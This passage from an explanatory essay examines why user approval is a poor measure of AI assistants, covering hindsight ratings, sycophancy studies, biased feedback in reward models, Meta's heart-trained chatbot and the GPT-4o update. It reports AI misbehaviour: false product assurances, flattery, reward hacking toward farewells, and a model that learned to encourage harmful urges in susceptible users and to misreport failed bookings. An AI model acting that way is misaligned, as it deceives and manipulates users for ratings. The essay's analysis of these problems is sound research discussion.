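Rationalization should therefore be strongest when the options were close, their quality is hard to judge and the user rarely sees how the alternative would have done. Regret becomes more likely when the product obviously fails or a rival visibly does better. Users could have both reactions to the same assistant, defending its writing style but regretting their choice when it crashes.

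It is less clear whether being able to cancel, as with a monthly subscription, matters. Psychologists have compared reversible and irreversible choices, but they used the original free-choice experiment. Izuma and Murayama think the differences between the two kinds of choice may well be real, but that researchers need to repeat the studies with a corrected design.

### From art prints to software

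Most of the experiments asked students to choose between two options they would never live with. Someone who uses an assistant every day keeps getting new evidence about it, which could correct an early bias. But the evidence is often ambiguous, and even experienced software developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. A user may also face the choice again at every renewal, and may have defended it to colleagues, as Johansson's participants defended the faces they thought they had chosen.

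The spread between two options also overstates the effect on a satisfaction report, because it includes the drop in the rejected option's rating. A company asks its customers about the product they chose, so thinking less of a competitor doesn't change their answer.

We can roughly estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve, and 70% of users would be satisfied with an assistant that someone else had picked for them. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, choosing widened the gap between the chosen and rejected prints by one place in a ranking of 15. If half of that came from the chosen print rising, it rose half a place, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The same shift would raise satisfaction with the assistant from 70% to 74%.

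The face experiment suggests a larger effect. Believing they had chosen a face raised people's final ratings of it by 0.43 standard deviations, and a shift of that size would raise satisfaction from 70% to 83%. That is probably too high for software, because the experiment compared these faces with ones people knew they had rejected, whereas people given an assigned assistant have neither chosen nor rejected it. Even this increase is smaller than the rise from 70% to 90% that selective reporting produced in the earlier example.

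Any extra approval that comes from choosing a product should largely cancel out when a company compares two versions of an assistant by assigning users to them at random. If users instead sign up to try the new version, its ratings will include any approval that comes from having chosen it, as well as the enthusiasm that made them sign up.

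## Approval given before the consequences are known

Someone who asks an AI assistant to draft a message to her brother can approve of the draft within seconds, but she finds out whether sending it was wise only when he replies. People likewise give most satisfaction reports on AI before they know the consequences, so the reports record what they expect from an answer. The fourth premise behind the 90% rating is that this expectation is a sign of benefit. That is a safe assumption for a limerick, since any benefit comes from reading it, but advice about money, health or relationships takes longer to prove good or bad.

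One way to test the premise is to ask users to rate the advice or product twice, before and after they see what followed from it. If a user's second rating, called a hindsight rating, is much lower than the first, the early approval was misleading.

### Rating a purchase twice

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran this test with 200 people in a simulated online store. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask a chatbot about the feature they needed or the price. They then decided whether to buy anything and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

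Half of the participants used a chatbot that the researchers had trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings. A larger AI model provided both sets of ratings in place of people, by playing a shopper and picking the better of two conversations. It picked as soon as the shopper had made a decision for the first chatbot, but only after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out for the second.

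| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for someone who buys nothing and −1 for someone whose product doesn't meet their requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a person who spends $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return what they bought.

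A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots, and might have released the worse one because it scored 0.05 points higher. Among people who used the worse chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. After talking to the chatbot, a shopper believes there is a chance *b* that a television meets the requirement. The real chance is *p*. Count a suitable television as +1 and an unsuitable one as −1, and ignore the price:

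expected value of buying = *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1

actual value of buying, on average = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The chatbot can raise the score the shopper expects by finding a better television or by sounding surer about a bad one, but only a better television raises the score the shopper gets. In one of the researchers' examples, none of the products had 8K resolution, so *p* was 0. A truthful chatbot would say so, and the shopper would buy nothing and score 0. A false assurance that raised *b* to 0.9 would lead the shopper to expect 0.8 and get −1. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave such an assurance, claiming that two of the products had 8K resolution. The one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

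For this to work, the simulated outcomes must be independent of what the chatbot told the shopper, so that the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. They don't have to be perfectly accurate. The benefit also extended beyond shopping to a test of how well models avoid making things up. The model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the model before either kind of training.

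Hindsight was unusually easy in the store, however. Liang and colleagues gave participants their requirements and then told buyers whether the product met them, so nobody had to work out what they needed or wait a year to find out. The experiment shows that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in quality. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, which is harder to determine where no one can look up the right answer.

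### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask an AI about an argument with a friend or relative can approve of its answer before they know the consequences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models side with the person asking. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

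The affirmation can be hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model never said outright that he was right, but it answered that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated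 effect of sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

| | First written experiment (804 people) | Second written experiment (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

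People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologize. In their letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

Approval also did not reflect how much the advice influenced people. Participants in the second experiment trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much. A company therefore could not have inferred from lower ratings that its assistant had become less persuasive.

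Whether the sycophantic replies harmed anyone depends on who was right. The written disputes had an outside verdict, though only from Reddit. The live conversations had none, and some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. The experiments also can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because every sycophantic reply endorsed the user's behavior and every comparison reply disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because readers often took neutral replies as agreement.

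In a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University discussed the choice of outside judges. Cheng and colleagues accept in their response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral source. Close friends might side with the user more or less often than strangers do, and nobody has yet compared AI with friends in this way.

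Users who mistook an AI's agreement for a lack of bias would have little reason to rate it lower for agreeing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a similar reaction in political discussions. It describes three experiments, the first of which had 1,083 Americans and used gun control as its topic. People considered a chatbot unbiased when it validated their views and biased when it challenged them.

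None of these participants rated the advice in hindsight. Someone who refused to apologize in March might have lost a friend by June and changed their mind about the advice, or might have been glad the friendship ended.

### Approval in real conversations

Conversations between Claude and its users occasionally last long enough to include the consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgments that do not reflect the user's own values, and actions that go against those values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

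The estimate of how common the problem is comes from 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. User approval was measured in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

In both samples, the classifiers separated conversations that could cause harm from those with signs that it had occurred. An assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot could lead the user to hold a false belief. If the user then confronts a supposed conspirator, the harm has probably occurred. For harm involving actions, the typical case was a message to a partner or relative that Claude wrote and the user sent.

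| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, all conversations | Signs of actual harm, all conversations | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

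Moderate potential was more common, occurring in between 1 in 250 and 1 in 100 conversations for each kind of harm. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The potentially harmful conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. But approval was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values. Many of these people had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

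People who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of Claude. They told it things like "you've opened my eyes", and some went on to end relationships or prepare public announcements. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. They resemble Carla, except that some had already been harmed by the mistake and blamed something else. Asking for ratings later would not have helped, because the consequences had not changed their minds.

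The fall in approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharma and colleagues point out that the classifiers often recognized harmful actions and value judgments by the user's expressions of regret. People who regret a conversation are likely to rate it poorly. The finding about false beliefs does not have this problem, because the signs of harm there included enthusiasm and action as well as regret.

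The higher approval for potentially harmful conversations has other possible explanations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have approved of a useful paragraph and barely noticed the flattery. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic thinks the rated conversations probably overrepresent both very good and very bad experiences. If satisfied users were especially likely to press thumbs-up in emotional conversations, the odds formula shows that approval would be higher there even if no larger share of users was satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes it less likely that differences between subjects, such as coding and relationships, explain the result.

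Trends in the rated sample are similarly hard to interpret. Potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of the sample over the year, particularly after May 2025. Claude may have become more harmful, or its users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Claude may also have made fewer obvious errors, so that fewer people rated conversations to complain about them and emotional conversations took up more of the sample.

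### Harm that never reaches the transcript

Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because the classifiers could detect harm only if it appeared in the same conversation. If a user sends a disastrous message and never returns to that conversation, the classifiers miss the harm. Users who do return may not mention what happened, and others never realize that anything went wrong.

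Classifier mistakes could also have inflated the count, because signs of harm were so rare. Of 1.5 million conversations, the classifiers flagged roughly 720 for false beliefs and 270 for actions. Wrongly flagging even 1 in 5,000 conversations would have added 300 false cases. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the classifiers' severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that comparison is weak evidence about errors this rare. The missing cases probably outnumber the false ones, since few people would go back to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out, but this is a judgment about how people behave and can't be confirmed from the transcripts.

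### A test of a reward model

If users approve of potentially harmful answers, a reward model might favor them too. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model (they call it a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from an assistant, for instance by asking it to make a personal decision for the user. Claude answered each prompt 32 times, and another AI model labeled the answers that supported the harmful pattern. The researchers then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. If the reward model tended to score harmful answers higher, they should have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew.

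If half of Claude's answers to a prompt are harmful, a reward model whose scores were unrelated to harm would pick a harmful answer half the time, however many answers it chose from. A reward model that always scored harmless answers higher would pick a harmful answer from a set of eight only if all eight were harmful, which would happen about 0.4% of the time.

The actual reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it picked a harmful one. It therefore did not favor harmful answers, as users apparently did, but it offered little protection against them. The AI judge's inconsistency could have hidden a modest preference for or against such answers, and the prompts were far from typical.

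### Which verdict should count

When a buyer praises a chatbot and an hour later returns the television it recommended, most people would trust the return more than the praise. The praise was a prediction of how the purchase would go. By the time of the return, the buyer knew everything they had known earlier and had also seen the result. The decision to return the television is still the buyer's own judgment, so a company that gives it more weight does not have to decide what is good for the buyer.

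This is hard to extend to all advice because people looking back credit advice for lucky outcomes, rely on memory, and may have changed since they received it.

Besides adding noise to approval ratings, luck can make good advice score lower than bad advice. Suppose a trip costs $1,000, there is a 20% chance that the traveler will have to cancel, and insurance costs $100. Buying insurance is good advice, because going without it costs $200 on average. But of every 100 travelers who follow the advice, 80 take the trip and would have been $100 better off ignoring it. If all 100 judge the advice by their own outcome, it gets 20% approval, while advice to skip the insurance gets 80%.

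Collecting more hindsight ratings would not correct this, because each traveler's rating counts the same whether the advice cost $100 or $1,000. Averaging the money that travelers gained or lost gives the right answer, since the insured lose $100 on average and the rest lose $200. Hindsight is therefore more useful as a record of what happened than as another thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem because their measure of utility reflected the size of the gain and nothing in their store depended on chance.

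The second difficulty is choice-supportive memory, which may lead people to remember an assistant they chose as better than it was. A company can reduce this effect by showing users the original conversation when it asks for the later rating. It is harder to get ratings from people who have left in the meantime. Waiting for the consequences therefore makes the fourth premise safer but weakens the second premise, that present users resemble everyone who tried the product.

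There is also no obvious time to ask. A blunt message to a brother might look like a mistake after a week but like the start of a better relationship after a year. The right time to ask about a tax return is probably after the tax authority has checked it, but any date would be arbitrary for advice to leave a marriage.

### When the product changes the person judging it

A user may approve in hindsight because the product has changed what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the general problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can get. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to match their circumstances.

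A user who has let an assistant write every difficult message for two years might now find it hard to write alone, and say that being able to do so never mattered much. The user would be sincere and well informed about the messages, but might have said the opposite if writing alone were still easy.

Some changes of this kind are not losses. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS usually don't need to know how to steer by the stars. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking what happens when the lost option returns. Someone who has learned that they dislike writing will still dislike it, whereas an adapted preference tends to reverse. A fairer test than taking the assistant away for a month would be to help users regain the skill and then let them choose whether to use the assistant. People who lose the assistant may miss it simply because it is useful,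 as they would miss their glasses.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul, also a philosopher, imagines a harder case, in which you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love their new lives, but you cannot know what it is like until you become one, and becoming one will change what you care about. Your friends' reports are honest and based on experience, but even a survey with a 100% response rate would not settle whether you should become a vampire, because everyone who answered would have a vampire's tastes.

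Paul thinks real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, can have the same structure. A long relationship with an AI companion might too. Suppose a man comes to prefer the AI's company to his friends'. He is content, but the prospect would have dismayed him two years earlier. His later self knows more about the companion, and his earlier self perhaps knew more about the friends. Neither self's rating can show which was right. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become.

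Few conversations with an assistant change the user so deeply. For most everyday advice, such as which television to buy, the user's later judgment is still better than the one they gave at the time.

### The objection from paternalism

People who enjoy an assistant's support may resent a researcher who calls it harmful. Someone who has just quarreled with a sister may want comfort, know that it is one-sided, and feel better for it. A company that overrules this person's approval because it thinks criticism would help more is treating an adult like a child and imposing its own idea of a good life on millions of people.

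Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deferring to someone else's judgment as harmful in itself. They think each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that replaces a user's values with better ones, even with kind intentions, risks the same harm as one that flatters. Their argument against relying on approval therefore does not justify letting a company decide how people should live.

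Approval based on a false belief is a poor guide to what the person wants. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back without infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. The shopper who approved of the chatbot wanted an 8K television. Giving less weight to that approval respects the shopper's own aim, as their decision to return the television confirms. Following immediate ratings is not neutral either, because it favors the shopper's first opinion over the second.

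This reply works for a mistake that the user would recognize. It is weaker for people who never come to doubt a false belief, as apparently happened with many of Claude's users. In those cases, the argument for an honest answer has to rest on the facts, such as whether the surveillance is real, and on the harm to others, such as a colleague whom the user wrongly accuses. This argument does not require the company to judge how the user ought to live.

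The reply is weakest when no fact is in dispute. If the person who quarreled with her sister asked for comfort and knew she was getting it, her approval is good evidence that the assistant did what she wanted. If she asked for an honest opinion and got comfort disguised as one, her approval is much less informative, though she might give both conversations the same thumbs-up.

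## User approval as training data

Companies also train assistants on satisfaction reports, so a bias in who reports can change the answers that everyone receives. Suppose one person gets flattery disguised as an honest opinion and presses thumbs-up, while another recognizes the flattery and closes the window without rating it. Training on the one rating makes flattery more likely in the next version and may also affect which users remain to rate that version.

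### What a reward model learns from biased votes

Statisticians call the usual formula for turning a reward model's scores into predicted preferences the Bradley–Terry model. It implies that the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B) = score of A − score of B

If people are evenly divided, the difference is 0. If they prefer A by two to one, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

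The reward model learns only from votes, however, and some people who have a preference never cast one. Let *a* be the rate at which people who prefer A vote, and *b* the rate for people who prefer B. The ratio of votes is then the ratio of preferences multiplied by *a*/*b*, just as selective reporting multiplied the odds of approval. Taking logarithms gives:

learned difference = true difference + ln(*a*/*b*)

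Suppose 1,000 people each see two answers, one that opens by praising their question and one that is direct, and 500 prefer each. If 20% of those who prefer the praising answer vote but only 10% of the others do, the company receives 100 votes for the praising answer and 50 for the direct one. The reward model then scores the praising answer 0.69 higher, although equal numbers of people prefer each. Even if 600 people preferred the direct answer, it would lose by 60 votes to 80.

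Low voting rates do no harm if they are the same for every answer. Let *c* be the rate at which people who prefer a particular answer vote for it. Then, apart from a constant that affects every answer equally:

learned score = true score + ln *c*

If only 10% of users vote, whichever answer they prefer, every Bradley–Terry score falls by 2.3 (the natural log of 10) and the ranking stays the same. But if people vote more readily for cheerful answers, the reward model learns to score cheerfulness as if it were quality. The biased votes fit the Bradley–Terry model as well as unbiased votes would, but with different scores, so checking the fit cannot reveal the bias.

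Meta's heart data contain a large but harmless distortion. Han and colleagues raised the share of training messages with a heart from about 0.1% to 10% so that their reward model had enough examples to learn from. This multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111 and added 4.7 to every score, but it did not change the order of the answers as long as the researchers sampled at random.

Reporting rates that vary by topic mostly cancel too, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed AI product whose quality was estimated at 34% from user feedback and 83% after correction, with bias factors of more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction. Such bias would badly distort an estimate of satisfaction, but it need not favor either of two answers to the same question. Biases are dangerous when they differ between possible answers to one prompt, for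 example because one answer is warmer than another or refuses the request.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Training an assistant to earn higher scores can make it regularly do something the reward model favors only slightly. Han and colleagues had their model write four answers to each prompt, used the best-scoring one to update the model, and repeated the process.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers begin with praise, the answers are otherwise equally good, and the reward model scores praise slightly higher. In a set of four answers, at least one begins with praise 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and one of the answers with praise then always scores highest. If the assistant learns to use praise in 34% of its answers, the next round raises the figure to 81% and the round after that to more than 99%.

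The size of the scoring error makes no difference in this example, because the highest score wins whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.69. In practice, answers also differ in quality, so a better answer often wins despite a small bias against it. Developers also usually penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which slows the change.

### What Meta's chatbot did to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on the judgments of paid annotators. The researchers then randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

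| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was real but small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The chatbot earned the extra hearts partly by sounding more cheerful. It also tried to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly.

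People often add a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. A user who spent half an hour getting good advice might put the heart on the farewell, so the reward model attributed the value of the advice to the farewell.

Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, such as declining to help with something dangerous. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

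Han and colleagues had good evidence that their reward model could predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the farewells. A reward model can therefore predict approval accurately for ordinary answers and still be a poor target for training.

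The fall in helpfulness does not prove that users were worse off, because the helpfulness score is a prediction of what annotators would prefer, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities can differ from users'. But saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is a failure by either standard.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update shows the same problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account a few days later said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

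A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Let *w* be the weight on thumbs ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 higher on the thumbs signal. Its combined advantage is:

*w* × 1 − (1 − *w*) × 0.5 = 1.5*w* − 0.5

The honest answer wins as long as the weight *w* is below one-third. A company could raise *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 and see no harm, then raise it to 0.4 and find that the flattering answer wins every time. OpenAI similarly thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

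OpenAI's tests with users could not reliably catch a model that had learned to earn approval, because such a model would do well on what they measured: thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

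After the release, many users complained publicly that the chatbot was absurdly flattering. They may have differed from the users in the test, and flattery that pleases someone once may irritate them after a week. OpenAI restored the previous version, but its CEO, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, had been too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

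It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In its own account, OpenAI was more cautious and said that the assistant's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases. Neither account gives results for the same update without the thumbs data, which would be the clearest test.

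User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before that update. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote someone who worked on the model, who said that training on user feedback gave daily use a "'wow' bump". *Sam Altman's sprint* adds that ChatGPT showed users side-by-side comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on the results improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Users were probably responding to something those tests did not measure, which could have been useful warmth as well as flattery.

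### Paid raters and real users

Paid raters avoid several of these distortions. They judge the answers a developer assigns them, so a dull answer is as likely to get a rating as a delightful one. They can quit, but disliking the product doesn't remove them from the data the way it removes dissatisfied customers. They also have no purchase to defend.

A paid rater who approves a draft message to someone else's brother will never see the brother's reply. The user who sends the message will, and also knows details the rater can only guess, such as whether the brother is easily offended. Seeing the reply is the user's main advantage, but the rating can reflect it only if the user waits until the reply arrives. When there is a rating button under each answer, most users rate before then.

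Paid raters also disagree with each other about what makes a good answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers by how engaging they were. The resulting reward models picked the same answer as a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Careful recruitment can't remove this disagreement if people enjoy different things.

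Outsiders cannot easily compare the two kinds of data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no openly released model had come with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Many new projects use feedback from other AI models instead of collecting such data.

### Models that targeted susceptible users

An AI usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. But it may have a lot of information about a user from the conversation, and it can use this to tailor its answer to please that person.

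In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small AI model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and approved if it encouraged those urges. The model almost always behaved properly before training, but began encouraging the urges within a few rounds.

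The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible in this way. The model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It recognized them from their background information, and the effect persisted even when that information did not say they were gullible.

Such a small group can have this effect because a model that can tell users apart can raise the group's ratings without lowering anyone else's. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement changes a susceptible user's rating by +1 and anyone else's by −1. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the susceptible users changes the average by +0.02, so training would favor it, and a company that looked at average ratings would see a tiny improvement.

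Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Models trained on conversations where 2% of users were susceptible scored about the same on tests for sycophancy and toxic language as before training. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, but even at up to 75% of the training data, these did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data, which worked better in some settings but backfired in one. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped making false claims of success but learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

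The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so these experiments do not measure how many real people would do so. They do show that if a model can recognize the people who reliably approve of harmful answers, good ratings from everyone else do not protect those people, even if they are few.

### Who rates the next version

Each version of an assistant affects which users stay, and those users provide the ratings used to train the next one. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, half of whom prefer flattering answers and half plain ones, and all of them rate answers equally often. The company releases a slightly more flattering version. Each month, 5% of the users who prefer flattery leave, as do 20% of those who prefer plain answers.

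After four months, 407 users who like flattery and 205 who prefer plain answers remain. Two-thirds of the votes now favor flattery, so the reward model scores it 0.69 higher than plainness, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company responds with more flattery, users who prefer plain answers will probably leave faster.

Attrition and selective reporting add together in the reward model's scores. Let *k*₁ be the share of users who prefer flattery and stay each month, as a fraction of that group, and *k*₀ the same figure for users who prefer plain answers. After *t* months:

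learned difference = true difference + ln(*a*/*b*) + *t* × ln(*k*₁/*k*₀)

Here the true difference is the difference among everyone who started, *a* is the voting rate of users who like flattery, and *b* is the voting rate of the others. If *a*/*b* is also 2, the votes favor flattery by about four to one after four months. New users would slow this shift, as they slow the rise in approval. People who left would have no influence on the next version.

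Frequent users also have more chances to rate conversations than occasional users. Someone who has 20 conversations a day can rate 140 a week, while someone who has one conversation a week can rate only that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused their problems, since lonely or troubled people may use it more. Either way, a company that counts every rating equally would give these users the most influence over how its assistant behaves.

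Companies have a practical reason to keep training on current users. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether the training conversations came from users of the latest model or of earlier ones. Engagement among people who used the characters was 10.6% higher with the version trained on the latest conversations. The researchers limit the resulting imbalance somewhat by capping each character at 3% of the conversations and reserving at least 10% for first messages, including those from people who never return.

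The end of GPT-4o shows how small a model's remaining group of users can become. In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire the model, Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, roughly 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many protested that its replacement was colder. Their attachment seems to have been sincere, but surveying them would have revealed very little about the other 99.9%. Many of those who moved on may have done so because the newer models were better, not because they disliked GPT-4o.

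Such a loop may not always favor flattery. Meta's goodbyes could have driven away people who wanted longer conversations, leaving behind users who preferred brief ones. The loop depends on whether training changes the assistant in a way that also affects who leaves.

### What users notice that models miss

Companies still have reason to listen to their users. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI called thumbs ratings "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Written complaints are even more useful because users can explain the problem.

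Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much complaints help AIs improve answers. They had one AI plant a fault in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. For example, it could turn a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database into one that deletes every account. The same AI and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback about the fault. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 answers that users had criticized in real conversations.

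| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted faults | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, planted faults | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted faults are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answers. An AI judge decided whether each fault had been fixed, and its decisions closely matched those of human checkers on planted faults but only weakly on real conversations. In the real conversations, it also counted a fault as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked, which favors a model that has seen the request.

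Another AI judge often failed to recognize the benefit of feedback. In real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Models seem to be worse at judging faults they cannot find themselves. A company that replaced its users' feedback with an AI's opinion could therefore lose the complaints it most needed.

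Users' complaints still need to be sorted before a model is trained on them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only about 48% of the critical remarks applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the first recipe was not wrong, and training on the complaint could lead the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The study covered only criticism, so it isn't evidence that a thumbs-up is reliable.

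Real conversations can also expose mistakes that come from paid raters. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's characters answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and that the reward model was biased toward the English answers. After they added examples based on these failures and collected new comparisons, wrong-language answers fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### How companies combine the signals

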